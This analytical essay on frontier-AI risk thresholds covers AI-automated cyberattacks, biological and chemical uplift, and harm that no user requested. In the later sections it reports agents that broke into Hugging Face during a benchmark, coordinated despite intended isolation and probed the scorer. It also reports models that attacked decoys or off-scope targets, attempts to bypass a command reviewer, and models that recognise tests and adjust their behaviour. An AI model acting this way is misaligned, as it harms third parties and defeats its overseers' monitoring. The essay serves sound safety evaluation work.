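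Storm-0940 used ARTEX to attack customers of a cloud backup service, and the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 organisations that the attackers compromised. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the group gained access to more than 2,250 organisations, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says these were attempts to sign in. The compromises Huntress identified amount to about 7% of those attempts.

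In the clearest case of an attack with almost no human work, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, beginning in late September 2026. His instructions were each under 100 characters long. Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions* attributes the details to Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who had previously believed that such attacks needed at least some human oversight. Fagerland estimates that the hacker spent about $5,000 on tokens, or $50 per successful breach.

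Those two figures imply about 100 successes, roughly 8% of the sites. The agents worked for an average of 23 hours on each successful attack, so the successes alone took about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. However, some of the evidence for individual breaches comes from the agents' own reports, and GTG-1002's experience is a reason to distrust those. Reuters could not establish whether the hacker had stolen any data.

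Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected to European politics and breached at least 14 of them. In another, agents broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. Anthropic suspects that affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters ran this second operation, and found that agents did nearly all of the work. The operators in these cases often didn't understand the systems they were attacking and left the details to the AI.

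Error correction is becoming automatic too. Agents working for a Russian espionage group checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had agents look for flaws in security products while its members were away. The agents tested each exploit on a laboratory copy of the product and edited it until it worked. One of these routines produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

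The evidence on general reliability is mixed. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that invented findings are quickly becoming less of a problem. They cite the software project curl. AI-written reports of imaginary bugs were a serious problem across the industry in 2025, but in 2026 curl was receiving more reports of real vulnerabilities than it had before AI. Yet after the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws that October, people posted hundreds of broken AI-generated exploits for them. An attacker can weed these out by running them on a test machine.

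Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed what the AI agents brought back, and used the results. It also warns against equating autonomy with harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it investigated.

Headlines can easily obscure the human work in an attack run by AI, as they did with the ransomware attack known as JadePuffer. The security firm Sysdig reported it in July 2026 as the first case of ransomware run by an agent. The agent broke into a server through a known flaw, recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds, encrypted more than 1,300 records and wrote the ransom note. But according to Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*, a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and given the agent database credentials stolen in an earlier break-in.

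In two cases discovered later, AI came closer to doing the remaining jobs without people. Google's threat researchers found a program called exploit_agent on an exposed server. When a software company fixes a flaw in a popular web application, exploit_agent compares the old code with the new to identify the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it at systems that haven't installed the fix. Google called this the first time it had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation with no "human in the loop", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

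The server also held data stolen from victims. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not establish that exploit_agent's exploits had led to the theft, or disclose how many organisations it had affected. The operator's configuration file labelled exploit_agent a pilot. It targeted only flaws that had already been fixed, so it would not meet the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that concerns unknown flaws, no matter how little its operator did.

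The other discovery came from Symantec, which had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. An attacker's agent tried to use it for free computing and revealed its full instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the agent was designed to take up to 100,000 actions without approval. It was meant to find its own targets, break in, steal credentials and install software that mines cryptocurrency. Mining makes money without a buyer or a ransom negotiation, so the design covers every job in the table except setting up the agent. However, the decoy did not run the attacker's tools, so Symantec saw the agent's design but did not observe a successful attack.

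Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, but it combines attacks that people ordered with cases in which AI systems escaped containment. Only the attacks that people ordered are evidence about how much work a human attacker still has to do.

Technical skill therefore no longer separates attackers as much as it used to. Anthropic reached much the same conclusion from 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. High-risk users differed from low-risk users in how well they orchestrated the AI. Orchestration is also a skill, but programs like ARTEX provide it to anyone who downloads them.

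### Working exploits overnight

None of these cases includes a known beginner working with one of the strongest models. In the closest example, Anthropic says that engineers at the company with "no formal security training" asked Claude Mythos Preview one evening to find flaws that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by the next morning.

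If the account is accurate, this one case disproves the claim that only a trained person can get such an exploit out of the model. The lack of a control group also matters less here than it would in a drug trial, because few engineers without security training would have written the exploit without the model.

But the remark does not include a success rate, and Anthropic does not state how many engineers tried, on how many programs, or how many failed. People tend to report successes, so the reported cases are a poor sample. Even one success in one attempt would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that succeeds only 2.5% of the time.

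The engineers were not typical novices either, because people who build AI systems for a living know how to phrase a request, run an agent and read an error message, and may have colleagues who know about security. Anthropic's staff may also have faced fewer restrictions on the model than customers do. An exploit is only one part of an attack. The anecdote supports the view that technically competent people can now delegate one skilled job to a model, at least some of the time.

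### Who finishes a ten-step attack

A simplified example shows what happens to skill as an agent takes over more of the work. Suppose that an attack has ten steps, that all of them must succeed, and that they are independent. A novice succeeds at each step with probability 0.5, an expert with 0.95 and an agent with 0.9. If the agent does a of the steps and a person does the others with probability s, the chance of finishing is

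P = 0.9ᵃ × s¹⁰⁻ᵃ

All of these figures are invented, as are the working times in the last two columns of the table. Those times are a full working day for each step a person does by hand, and an hour for a person to launch an agent that does everything.

| Steps the agent does | Novice finishes | Expert finishes | Novice's successes in 100 days | Expert's successes in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
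| None | 0.1% | 60% | 0.01 | 6 |
| Eight | 11% | 39% | 5 | 19 |
| All ten | 35% | 35% | 279 | 279 |

Without the agent, the expert is about 600 times as likely to finish as the novice. With eight steps automated, the expert is only 3.6 times as likely to finish. With ten automated, the expert has no advantage because no skill is needed.

Using the agent lowers the expert's chance of success on each attempt from 60% to 35%, but it lets the expert make far more attempts. Ten attempts by hand take 100 days and produce six successes. In the same 100 days, at eight hours a day, the expert can launch 800 agents and expect 279 successes, provided there are enough targets and enough money for tokens. A threshold based on how much the model improves an expert's chance of success per attempt would still class the model as harmless to give to experts, because that chance falls.

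When the agent takes over the last two steps, the novice's output rises about 52-fold. Only a factor of 3.2 comes from the better chance of success. The other factor of 16 comes from the time saved, which lets the novice start 800 attempts instead of 50.

The example assumes the agent is equally good at every step. Suppose it instead succeeds 97% of the time at eight steps but only 30% at the other two, perhaps because they involve avoiding detection. On its own, it completes all ten steps 7% of the time. That rises to 20% if a novice does the two weak steps, and to 71% if an expert does them. Skill then matters more than before, because a small amount of skilled work can keep a large amount of automated work from failing. A reverse engineer's hint had this effect in the university hacking contest.

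Assuming independence is also a simplification. A well-run network makes every step harder at once, so an agent may succeed against nearly all badly defended targets and almost no well-defended ones. More attempts would then barely help against the strongest defenders, which the agent's average success rate would not show.

### The danger of partial automation

Many evaluations test whether a model can complete a whole attack alone. Irregular, the security company that tested Astra, thinks this focus is mistaken and calls it an "autonomy-first bias" in *Offense at Scale*. A few steps in an attack, such as finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, have always needed a specialist. A model that speeds up those steps changes which attacks are practical, even if a person still runs the operation. A test that counts only complete attacks would show no change until the model could do every step.

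Irregular's underlying idea is that most organisations are safe because skilled attackers are scarce. A software company with 50 employees may have weak defences, but anyone able to mount an expert intrusion has better things to do. An attack is worth attempting if

p × V > w × h + k

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success would be worth, h is the number of hours a person has to spend, w is the value of an hour of that person's time and k is the cost of running the model. Some invented figures, with a 25% chance of success and time worth $100 an hour, show how far down the list of victims an attacker could go.

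| Method | Human hours | Cost of running the model | Smallest prize worth attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | None | $40,000 |
| Mostly automated | 10 | $50 | $4,200 |
| Fully automated | 0 | $50 | $200 |

Going from manual to mostly automated attacks already exposes every victim worth between $4,200 and $40,000, even though the model still can't attack anyone by itself. This is a strong argument against treating full autonomy as the point where danger begins. It also fits events so far, since a person chose targets and reviewed results in most of the damaging operations of 2026.

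The wider figures offer some support too. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers found disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, and that zero-day exploits reached 22 in August, compared with a monthly average of 8 in 2025. Most of this increase came before the quarter in which Google first saw exploitation without people. Attackers' use of AI can't explain all of the increase, because defenders and researchers also use AI to find flaws, and one month's count can easily be a fluke.

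Irregular sells evaluations and advertises them in its post. Measuring each step separately requires more tests than a single pass-or-fail attack, so Irregular stands to gain if developers agree with it. It also describes its own suite as testing whether models can complete realistic workflows "end-to-end", which is close to the practice it criticises. The argument is sound regardless of who makes it, because the inequality above depends on cost, not autonomy.

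### Why full autonomy deserves its own line

The best reason to keep a separate line for full autonomy is the number of attacks. With H hours of human time available and a budget of B for running models, an attacker can launch at most

N = min(H / h, B / k)

attacks. In the example above, one person with a 40-hour week and $5,000 could attempt an attack by hand about once every two and a half weeks. With most of the work automated, the same person could make four attempts a week. With all of it automated, human time drops out of the calculation and the budget allows 100. Mittelsteadt and colleagues make the same point about sophisticated operations, which they expect to depend mainly on processing power once agents can manage thousands of intrusions in parallel.

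Even a limited budget may not hold attackers back for long, because they also steal computing power. Mandiant, Google's incident response team, saw cases in 2026 in which intruders ran up more than $100,000 in AI charges on a victim's account in one day. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign using only other people's access keys.

However, an attacker gets much of this benefit before human work reaches zero. In the two examples from GTG-1002, the approvals took between seven and 30 minutes in total. If approvals were the only human work, one operator could approve about 80 to 340 intrusions in a 40-hour week. GTG-1002 had about 30 targets, so approvals alone would not have limited it. A threshold that an attacker could avoid by keeping one human approval would miss operations that human time barely limits.

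Some things change only when no human work remains. An agent that needs approval has to contact its operator, which takes time and creates traffic that defenders can look for. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect malware that makes its own decisions to need little or no such contact. Such malware could also continue at night, or after its operator had lost interest.

Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have spread without human direction for decades. But a conventional worm does the same thing everywhere, so one fix or detection rule can stop every copy. Defenders would lose that advantage against an agent that adapts its approach to each target, so independence combined with adaptation matters more than independence alone. However, Google's researchers found that current tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that are fairly easy to spot.

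Human work may still limit theft even after the whole break-in is automated, because a criminal who can rob 1,000 companies in a week still has to sell the data or negotiate with the victims. An attacker who wants to shut down hospitals or power stations has nothing to sell, so automating the attack leaves no step that takes up a person's time.

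## Expertise and laboratory work in biological and chemical thresholds

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack by running commands, but when a model designs a molecule, it only produces a file. Someone still has to obtain materials, run equipment and do the work by hand before a biological or chemical weapon can hurt anyone. This is probably the main reason developers kept treating people as the actors in these thresholds while some of them were already treating the model as the actor in cyber thresholds.

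According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, information from a model may not be enough for someone who lacks a laboratory and dangerous materials. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 also lists tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, among the factors that make real-world risk hard to estimate. The novice laboratory trial is consistent with this, because models that helped a great deal with on-screen tasks had no detectable effect on whether participants finished the laboratory work.

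Retrying is also slower in a laboratory than in hacking. Suppose each attempt at a task has an independent 20% chance of success. A hacking agent might make 20 attempts in a day, giving it a 99% chance of at least one success. If each laboratory attempt takes three weeks, a team can complete only two in two months, for a 36% chance. A patient team could make 17 attempts in a year and reach 98%, so slow experiments would delay it but probably not stop it.

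Testers also can't build a weapon to find out whether its design works, so they can only measure how good a plan looks to experts. In cybersecurity, by contrast, they can run an exploit on a spare machine.

### Replacing knowledge and replacing hands

A model could replace a person's knowledge, a person's physical work, or both. Suppose that a project succeeds only if the design is sound, the materials and equipment are available and the laboratory work goes well. If these are independent, the chance of success is

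P = k × m × w

where k, m and w are the chances of each. The figures below are invented. In them, the model improves only the design.

| | Sound design | Materials and equipment | Laboratory work | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 5% | 10% | 5% | 0.025% |
| Novice with the model | 80% | 10% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Well-equipped team alone | 5% | 90% | 80% | 3.6% |
| Team with the model | 80% | 90% | 80% | 58% |

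The model multiplies both chances by 16, which adds less than half a percentage point for the novice and 54 points for the team. Even with a perfect design, the novice's chance would be only 0.5%. If machines then did the novice's laboratory work as well as the team does it, the chance would rise another 16-fold, to 6.4%. Developers therefore have reason to watch for expert advice and laboratory automation separately, because either can greatly help someone who already has the other.

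### OpenAI's two conditions for Critical

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology in two ways. The first is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as one comparable in severity to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most dangerous class. Here the model contributes knowledge and people do the work. The second is to complete, once connected to tools and equipment, the full "engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a regulated or new biological threat "without human intervention", so that the model both supplies the knowledge and does the work.

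OpenAI's Critical threshold for biological and chemical threats requires the threat to be novel only when a person is involved. A model that could make a known, regulated threat by itself would be Critical, whereas one that helped a novice make the same threat would be High. OpenAI's cyber thresholds are different, since an agent that carries out well-known attacks unaided stays at High. The difference makes sense if the physical work is a large part of what prevents biological attacks, because a model that can do that work is dangerous even if the threat it makes is already known.

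The cycle ends once the threat has been created, before its release, whereas one of the Critical cyber conditions covers an entire attack. The second condition mentions only biological threats, although the category also includes chemical ones. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses those tests as indicators for the whole category.

The phrase "can be connected to tools and equipment" makes the threshold depend on what other companies sell. A model could cross it without changing if someone built a better laboratory robot. Better attack software can have the same effect in cybersecurity, but testers can write it themselves, while few can build a laboratory.

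### The claim that all biological thresholds concern uplift

The Frontier Model Forum wrote that all current biosafety thresholds focus on uplift to people. This claim describes the situation in about May 2025, when its list of company thresholds was current. It was already too broad then, because the list includes OpenAI's condition about a model working without human intervention, which OpenAI published in April 2025.

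The claim does fit the other companies on the list. Amazon's threshold concerned a non-expert who could reliably produce and deploy a weapon, and Google DeepMind's concerned a person or group with few resources. Microsoft raised its levels according to the person's skill and the novelty of the weapon. Meta came closest to dealing with laboratory work. One of its thresholds covered small groups that could consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols, though the people in those groups still did the work.

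The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on measuring help for people with little skill. But it also recommended checking whether a model could do biological research autonomously, possibly including the experiments, as one sign that the model might help non-experts. Under most of the listed thresholds, a developer could count such autonomy only as help for a person.

### Anthropic's change from help to substitution

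Anthropic has one threshold for known biological and chemical weapons and another for novel ones. The threshold for known weapons is still the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for novel weapons changed in May 2026, when version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect.

| Part | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
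|---|---|---|
| The model's role | Significantly help threat actors | Functionally substitute for scarce human expertise |
| The people using it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| The person they lack | Unstated | One of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds |
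| Baseline | Unstated in the threshold | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Harm | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In a note on the revision, Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, in the Opus 4.8 system card, it called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It believes its arguments that earlier models fell short of the old threshold also apply to the new one. Version 3.4, from July, kept the new wording.

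That assurance covers only models that didn't reach the threshold under the old wording. A model that did reach it could still fall below the new threshold. For example, a model might make an expert team much more likely to succeed but be unable to do what a world-leading specialist does. It would plausibly meet the old "significantly help" wording if the weapon would be far worse than COVID-19, but it would not meet the new substitution wording. In another respect, the revision made the threshold easier to reach, because a weapon no longer has to cause more harm than COVID-19 did.

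### How substitution differs from uplift

A substitution test compares the team that has the model with a team that has hired the specialist, not with the same team working alone. The model is a full substitute if

P(team with model) ≥ P(team with specialist)

If a team would succeed 10% of the time alone, 30% with the model and 50% with a specialist, the model triples the team's chances but doesn't replace the specialist. If a specialist raised the team's chances only from 10% to 12%, a model that did the same would fully replace the specialist but barely help the team. Anthropic guards against this second case by specifying expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons.

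The threshold still includes a team because the team supplies the money, the laboratory and people with trained hands, as in the invented example above, and lacks only the expertise. A chatbot that never acted by itself could therefore cross this Anthropic threshold. An agent that ran a robotic laboratory as well as a good technician would not cross it on that basis, since good technicians are not scarce. The agent might still meet OpenAI's second Critical condition, or cross Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if running the laboratory for someone counts as helping them.

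### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5

Opus 4.8 was an easy first case for the revised threshold. It was weaker than Mythos Preview, which had already fallen short, so Anthropic ran only automated tests and recruited no participants for new trials. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the threshold either, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

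Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have had to argue that this uplift was not significant, or that the resulting weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19. The short interval between the revision and the judgement shows that the wording matters, but not that Anthropic changed it for this model's sake.

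The strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 could replace a specialist came from a harmless exercise in crop protection. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a strategy against a hypothetical plant disease. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists, and three were plant-disease specialists, including two world leaders in relevant fields. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

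Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six pairs, the result could easily be luck. If the pairs' ranking were random, the chance of generalists taking the top two places would be

3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

The exercise also had no pairs working without the model, so it does not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. But the comparison was more demanding than the threshold in one way, because the specialists also had Mythos 5, whereas the threshold concerns replacing specialists in a world with only the AI of 2023. Generalists who matched those specialists would probably also have matched specialists working without the model.

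Graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. Nobody timed a team working without them, so the speed-up is only an informed opinion.

Mythos 5 took two automated tests from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, it had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an undisclosed function, then design better ones. It beat the 90th percentile of 57 human participants at prediction, and one of its eight designs beat the best participant's. In the other, it had to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. It did better overall than the other models and was less easily misled by unhelpful training data. Anthropic describes success on tests like these as necessary but insufficient for designing dangerous sequences.

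Anthropic's red-teamers, experts who probed Mythos 5 for dangerous abilities, called it the strongest model they had evaluated. Several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. They also found serious weaknesses. The model was good at recombining published ideas but rarely produced anything they considered new. It tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with it anyway. In a separate trial, five teams of three planned catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and every plan still had critical gaps.

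These weaknesses are good evidence that the model cannot fully replace a leading specialist, since noticing when a plan is going wrong is much of what a team would want from one. Some of the weaknesses may be temporary, as Anthropic expects better software and prompting to reduce some of the model's other faults, such as inventing citations and forgetting constraints during long sessions.

The judgement also depends on how one reads the threshold's wording. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 may already be able to replace world-class experts "in a few areas", but not in most. The threshold refers to work that would otherwise require recruiting one specialist, so the model might already be enough for a team whose only missing specialist worked in one of those few areas. Anthropic seems to read the threshold as requiring broader replacement, which is a reasonable interpretation but not the only one.

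The label made less difference than it might have, because Anthropic strengthened its safeguards anyway. Claude Fable 5, the version for general release, came with new filters that restrict advanced biology, and vetted users can apply for fuller access. Anthropic's plan for a model that crosses the threshold is also mainly to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the whole industry goes further and would probably require security that keeps even well-resourced groups from stealing a model. Anthropic acknowledges that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. The threshold assumes a well-resourced team, so theft by such a state is an important part of the risk.

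### Later judgements

In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the threshold for novel weapons. On 1 September it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5. Anthropic held that judgement "with some uncertainty" and released the public version with biological safeguards already used for an earlier model.

An outside critique, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, calls for new tests of the novel-weapons threshold, more trials with people, and independent risk assessments. MCNAIR believes the newest automated test for this threshold was the RNA task, which it dates to the Opus 4.8 system card of 28 May. The task seems to be older, because Anthropic says in that card that it had reported the scores in earlier cards.

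The request for more trials with people is the most important of the three. The RNA and gene-therapy tests measure narrow skills, whereas the threshold depends on whether a team could do without a specialist. A better trial would have four groups: generalists and specialists, each with and without the model. Researchers could then measure the specialists' advantage and how much of it the model removed. But there are perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists, so recruiting enough of them would be difficult.

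### What laboratory automation would add

This evidence provides little information about OpenAI's second Critical condition. Anthropic's trials and automated tests of Mythos 5 produced plans, ratings, designs and predictions, and Anthropic states that it could not verify in practice whether the model's biological designs would work. An engineering cycle in biology also includes building each design and measuring the result to improve the next one.

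One version of the RNA task imitated the last part of that cycle. The agent received eight scored reports from Mythos Preview's earlier attempts and had to improve on them. With the reports, Mythos 5 did better on three of four measures, which suggests that it can learn from previous rounds. But it also had twice as many tokens and 24 hours of tool use instead of two, so the reports may not explain all of the improvement. The agent worked entirely in software.

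In a laboratory, "without human intervention" would be a very strict condition. Suppose an automated laboratory has to perform 200 operations and each works 99% of the time. The chance of getting through all of them without a fault is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

In the other 87% of runs, someone might have to clear a jam or replace a part. If every such visit counts as intervention, the threshold measures the reliability of the robots more than the ability of the model. A threshold would be more useful if it separated repairs that require no knowledge of biology from decisions that do, such as whether a strange reading means a failed experiment or a faulty instrument. A person who only clears jams adds no expertise, although the work can't continue without them.

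Contract laboratories, which run experiments for paying customers, make the wording even harder to apply. In an ordinary research project, a model could design an experiment, hire a laboratory whose staff did all the physical work, and interpret the results. OpenAI's condition refers to tools and equipment, so such a project would probably not count as a cycle without human intervention. Yet the model would have replaced the customer's expertise, and the customer might have contributed only a goal and money.

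Hired laboratory workers can ask what an experiment is for and refuse to do it, whereas laboratory equipment will run it unchecked unless someone has built in a check. Full automation would therefore remove a safeguard as well as the need for labour, even if the machines worked no faster or better than the people they replaced.

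## Harm that no person asked for, and the safeguards it needs

A model can protect the public from misuse by refusing suspicious requests, but there is no request to refuse when it causes harm that no person asked for. The developer therefore has to estimate not only the model's ability to cause such harm, but also how often it takes harmful steps unasked and how often it has the access it would need.

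### Capability, propensity and opportunity

For a single task, a simple estimate is

P(harm) = C × T × O

where C is the chance that the model can do the harm, T the chance that it tries, and O the chance that it has the opportunity, such as a network connection or a working password. With a malicious user, T is close to 1 by assumption, and the user often arranges the opportunity too. Capability is then most of what remains to measure.

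Suppose that a model can break into a typical company half the time, attempts a break-in during one task in 10,000, and has the necessary access in one task in 50. The chance of a break-in is then one in a million per task, so if customers give the model 50 million tasks a month, it will cause about 50 break-ins a month. Anterola and colleagues' calculation for misuse starts from the number of attacks, but this one starts from the number of ordinary tasks, which is far larger. A model with the same access and a tenth of the skill that made an attempt in one task in 100 would cause ten times as many break-ins, yet it would rank as safer under a capability threshold.

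The three terms aren't independent, so a developer can't measure each one separately and multiply the averages. A model that is good at breaking out of test environments gives itself access that the developer had counted as zero. Skill can also raise or lower propensity. A stronger model has less need for shortcuts because it can solve more tasks honestly, but it also finds shortcuts that a weaker one would miss.

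Propensity and opportunity can rise together as well. Imagine a model that succeeds whenever it tries. Nine tenths of its tasks are routine. It never attempts a break-in during these, and has the access for one in 1% of them. The other tenth are hard security tasks, where it makes an attempt 5% of the time and has the access 50% of the time. Averaged over all tasks, T is 0.5% and O is 5.9%, which multiply to about 0.03%. The true rate is

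0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.25%

or more than eight times as high, because the model has the most access in exactly the tasks where it is most likely to misuse it. Anthropic's row on misaligned systems, which counts access and reliance as well as ability, comes closest to building opportunity into a threshold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, when some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

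Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. That aim doesn't look malicious until an agent acts on it, so a safeguard that screens for bad intentions would have had little to detect before the attack.

The benchmark asks agents to take control of remote machines, so hacking was the assignment, but nobody told them to attack a company outside the test. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the case as showing that advanced models can break rules "while pursuing assigned goals". The assignment doesn't excuse the attack on the company, though the people who set a hacking task arguably bear some responsibility for hacking. A penetration tester hired to attack a bank couldn't defend breaking into the bank's software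 supplier by saying that hacking was the job. The incident is strong evidence about what can happen in security testing, but weaker evidence about office work, where nothing in the task suggests breaking into anything.

Seven hundred agents out of 1,200 is 58%, but this is not a propensity of 58%, because the agents could influence one another. If each of 1,200 agents had only a 0.1% chance of starting an attack by itself, the chance that at least one would do so is

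1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

and others could then join in. A test that runs one agent at a time would record a rate of one in a thousand and give no warning of an attack by hundreds.

How often models do such things is disputed. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's claim in a lawsuit. Even if the count is right, 80 incidents could be a high or a tiny rate, depending on how many tasks OpenAI's agents carried out.

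### Tests of unauthorised action

Developers measure propensity by giving a model a task, leaving a forbidden route open and counting how often the model takes it. For its decoy test, OpenAI picked tasks from ExploitGym that were extremely hard or impossible, told the models to develop exploits, and let its safeguards monitor the runs without intervening. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in none and solved some of the tasks legitimately. These conditions make cheating more likely, so the 56% does not predict how Sol behaves for ordinary customers.

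A model that never misbehaves in a test may still have some propensity to misbehave. If it behaves well in all n runs, the upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without misbehaviour, in conditions that resemble real use.

Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to office work. It begins just after an automatic reviewer has refused to let the model run a command. The model can stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command, or exploit a badly configured setting to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI counts the last two as failures and reports that Astra never attempted to circumvent the reviewer. That clearly rules out the bypass, but it is less clear whether Astra ever retried a similar command.

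AISI got a very different result in a simulated supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real targets rely on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, without being asked to and on targets outside its assignment. Sol did so in 6.3%. AISI ran Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

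| Test | Setting | What counts | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Very hard or impossible exploit-writing tasks | An attempt to access a decoy | 56% | 0% |
| Refused command | Office-style work after a refusal | An attempt to get round the reviewer | Higher than Astra | 0% |
| Supply chain | A simulation with targets outside the assignment | A completed attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

### Why the tests rank the models differently

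OpenAI counted attempts, whereas AISI counted completed attacks, and completing an attack takes skill as well as an attempt. The share of runs with a completed attack is

T × S

where S is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose that in AISI's simulation Sol tried in 60% of runs and succeeded in 10.5% of its attempts, while Astra tried in 35% and succeeded in 83%. These figures are invented, but they give almost exactly the results that AISI reported. Sol would then have the higher propensity, as in OpenAI's test, and Astra would still complete more than four times as many attacks.

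So OpenAI may be right to call Astra its most aligned model even though Astra did worse in AISI's simulation. A developer estimating damage needs the rate of completed attacks. But failed attempts are a warning about later models, because on the invented figures, a model that combined Sol's propensity with Astra's skill would complete an attack in half of all runs.

Skill alone can't explain the results, though. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of AISI's runs, so it must have attempted one in at least that many, yet it attempted none in OpenAI's decoy test. Its propensity to attack therefore depends heavily on the situation. Sol's attempt rate in AISI's simulation could be anything from 6.3% upwards, so the published percentages don't show which model tried more often there.

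One possible explanation is that OpenAI based its decoy test on the Hugging Face incident and focused Astra's training on respecting security restrictions and authorised scope. Astra may have learned to avoid situations that resemble that incident more reliably than it learned the general rule. Differences in the instructions or in how tempting the forbidden route was could also matter.

Models can also recognise tests. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a news report on research by OpenAI, reports that stronger models notice signs of an artificial environment and adjust their behaviour to what developers expect. This would normally make models look safer in tests than they are. But tests can also overstate the danger. OpenAI found that models with more "metagaming", or reasoning about how they will be judged, obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar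 tests.

OpenAI responds by adding evidence from real use and from AI agents that search for misbehaviour. These agents can find problems that a fixed set of tests misses, but they don't show how common those problems are in practice, because what they find depends on their methods and resources. Estimating T still requires watching ordinary tasks.

### OpenAI's two lists of safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 framework has one list of safety arguments covering malicious users and another covering misaligned models. For each plausible route to severe harm, OpenAI must establish at least one of these arguments.

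| Argument | Threat | What OpenAI has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Malicious user | Users can't get the harmful ability out of the model |
| Usage monitoring | Malicious user | Monitors catch abusers before they do too much harm |
| Trust-based access | Malicious user | The people with access won't misuse it |
| Lack of autonomous capability | Misaligned model | The model can't carry out tasks by itself |
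| Value alignment | Misaligned model | The model avoids harm in new situations, without instructions |
| Instruction alignment | Misaligned model | The model follows instructions that rule out the harm, even vague ones |
| System oversight | Misaligned model | People or other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions |
| System architecture | Misaligned model | The model lacks the access or persistence to do the harm |

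The arguments about a misaligned model correspond closely to the terms in the product. A lack of autonomous capability lowers C, the two kinds of alignment lower T, and restricted permissions lower O. Oversight catches the attempts that remain.

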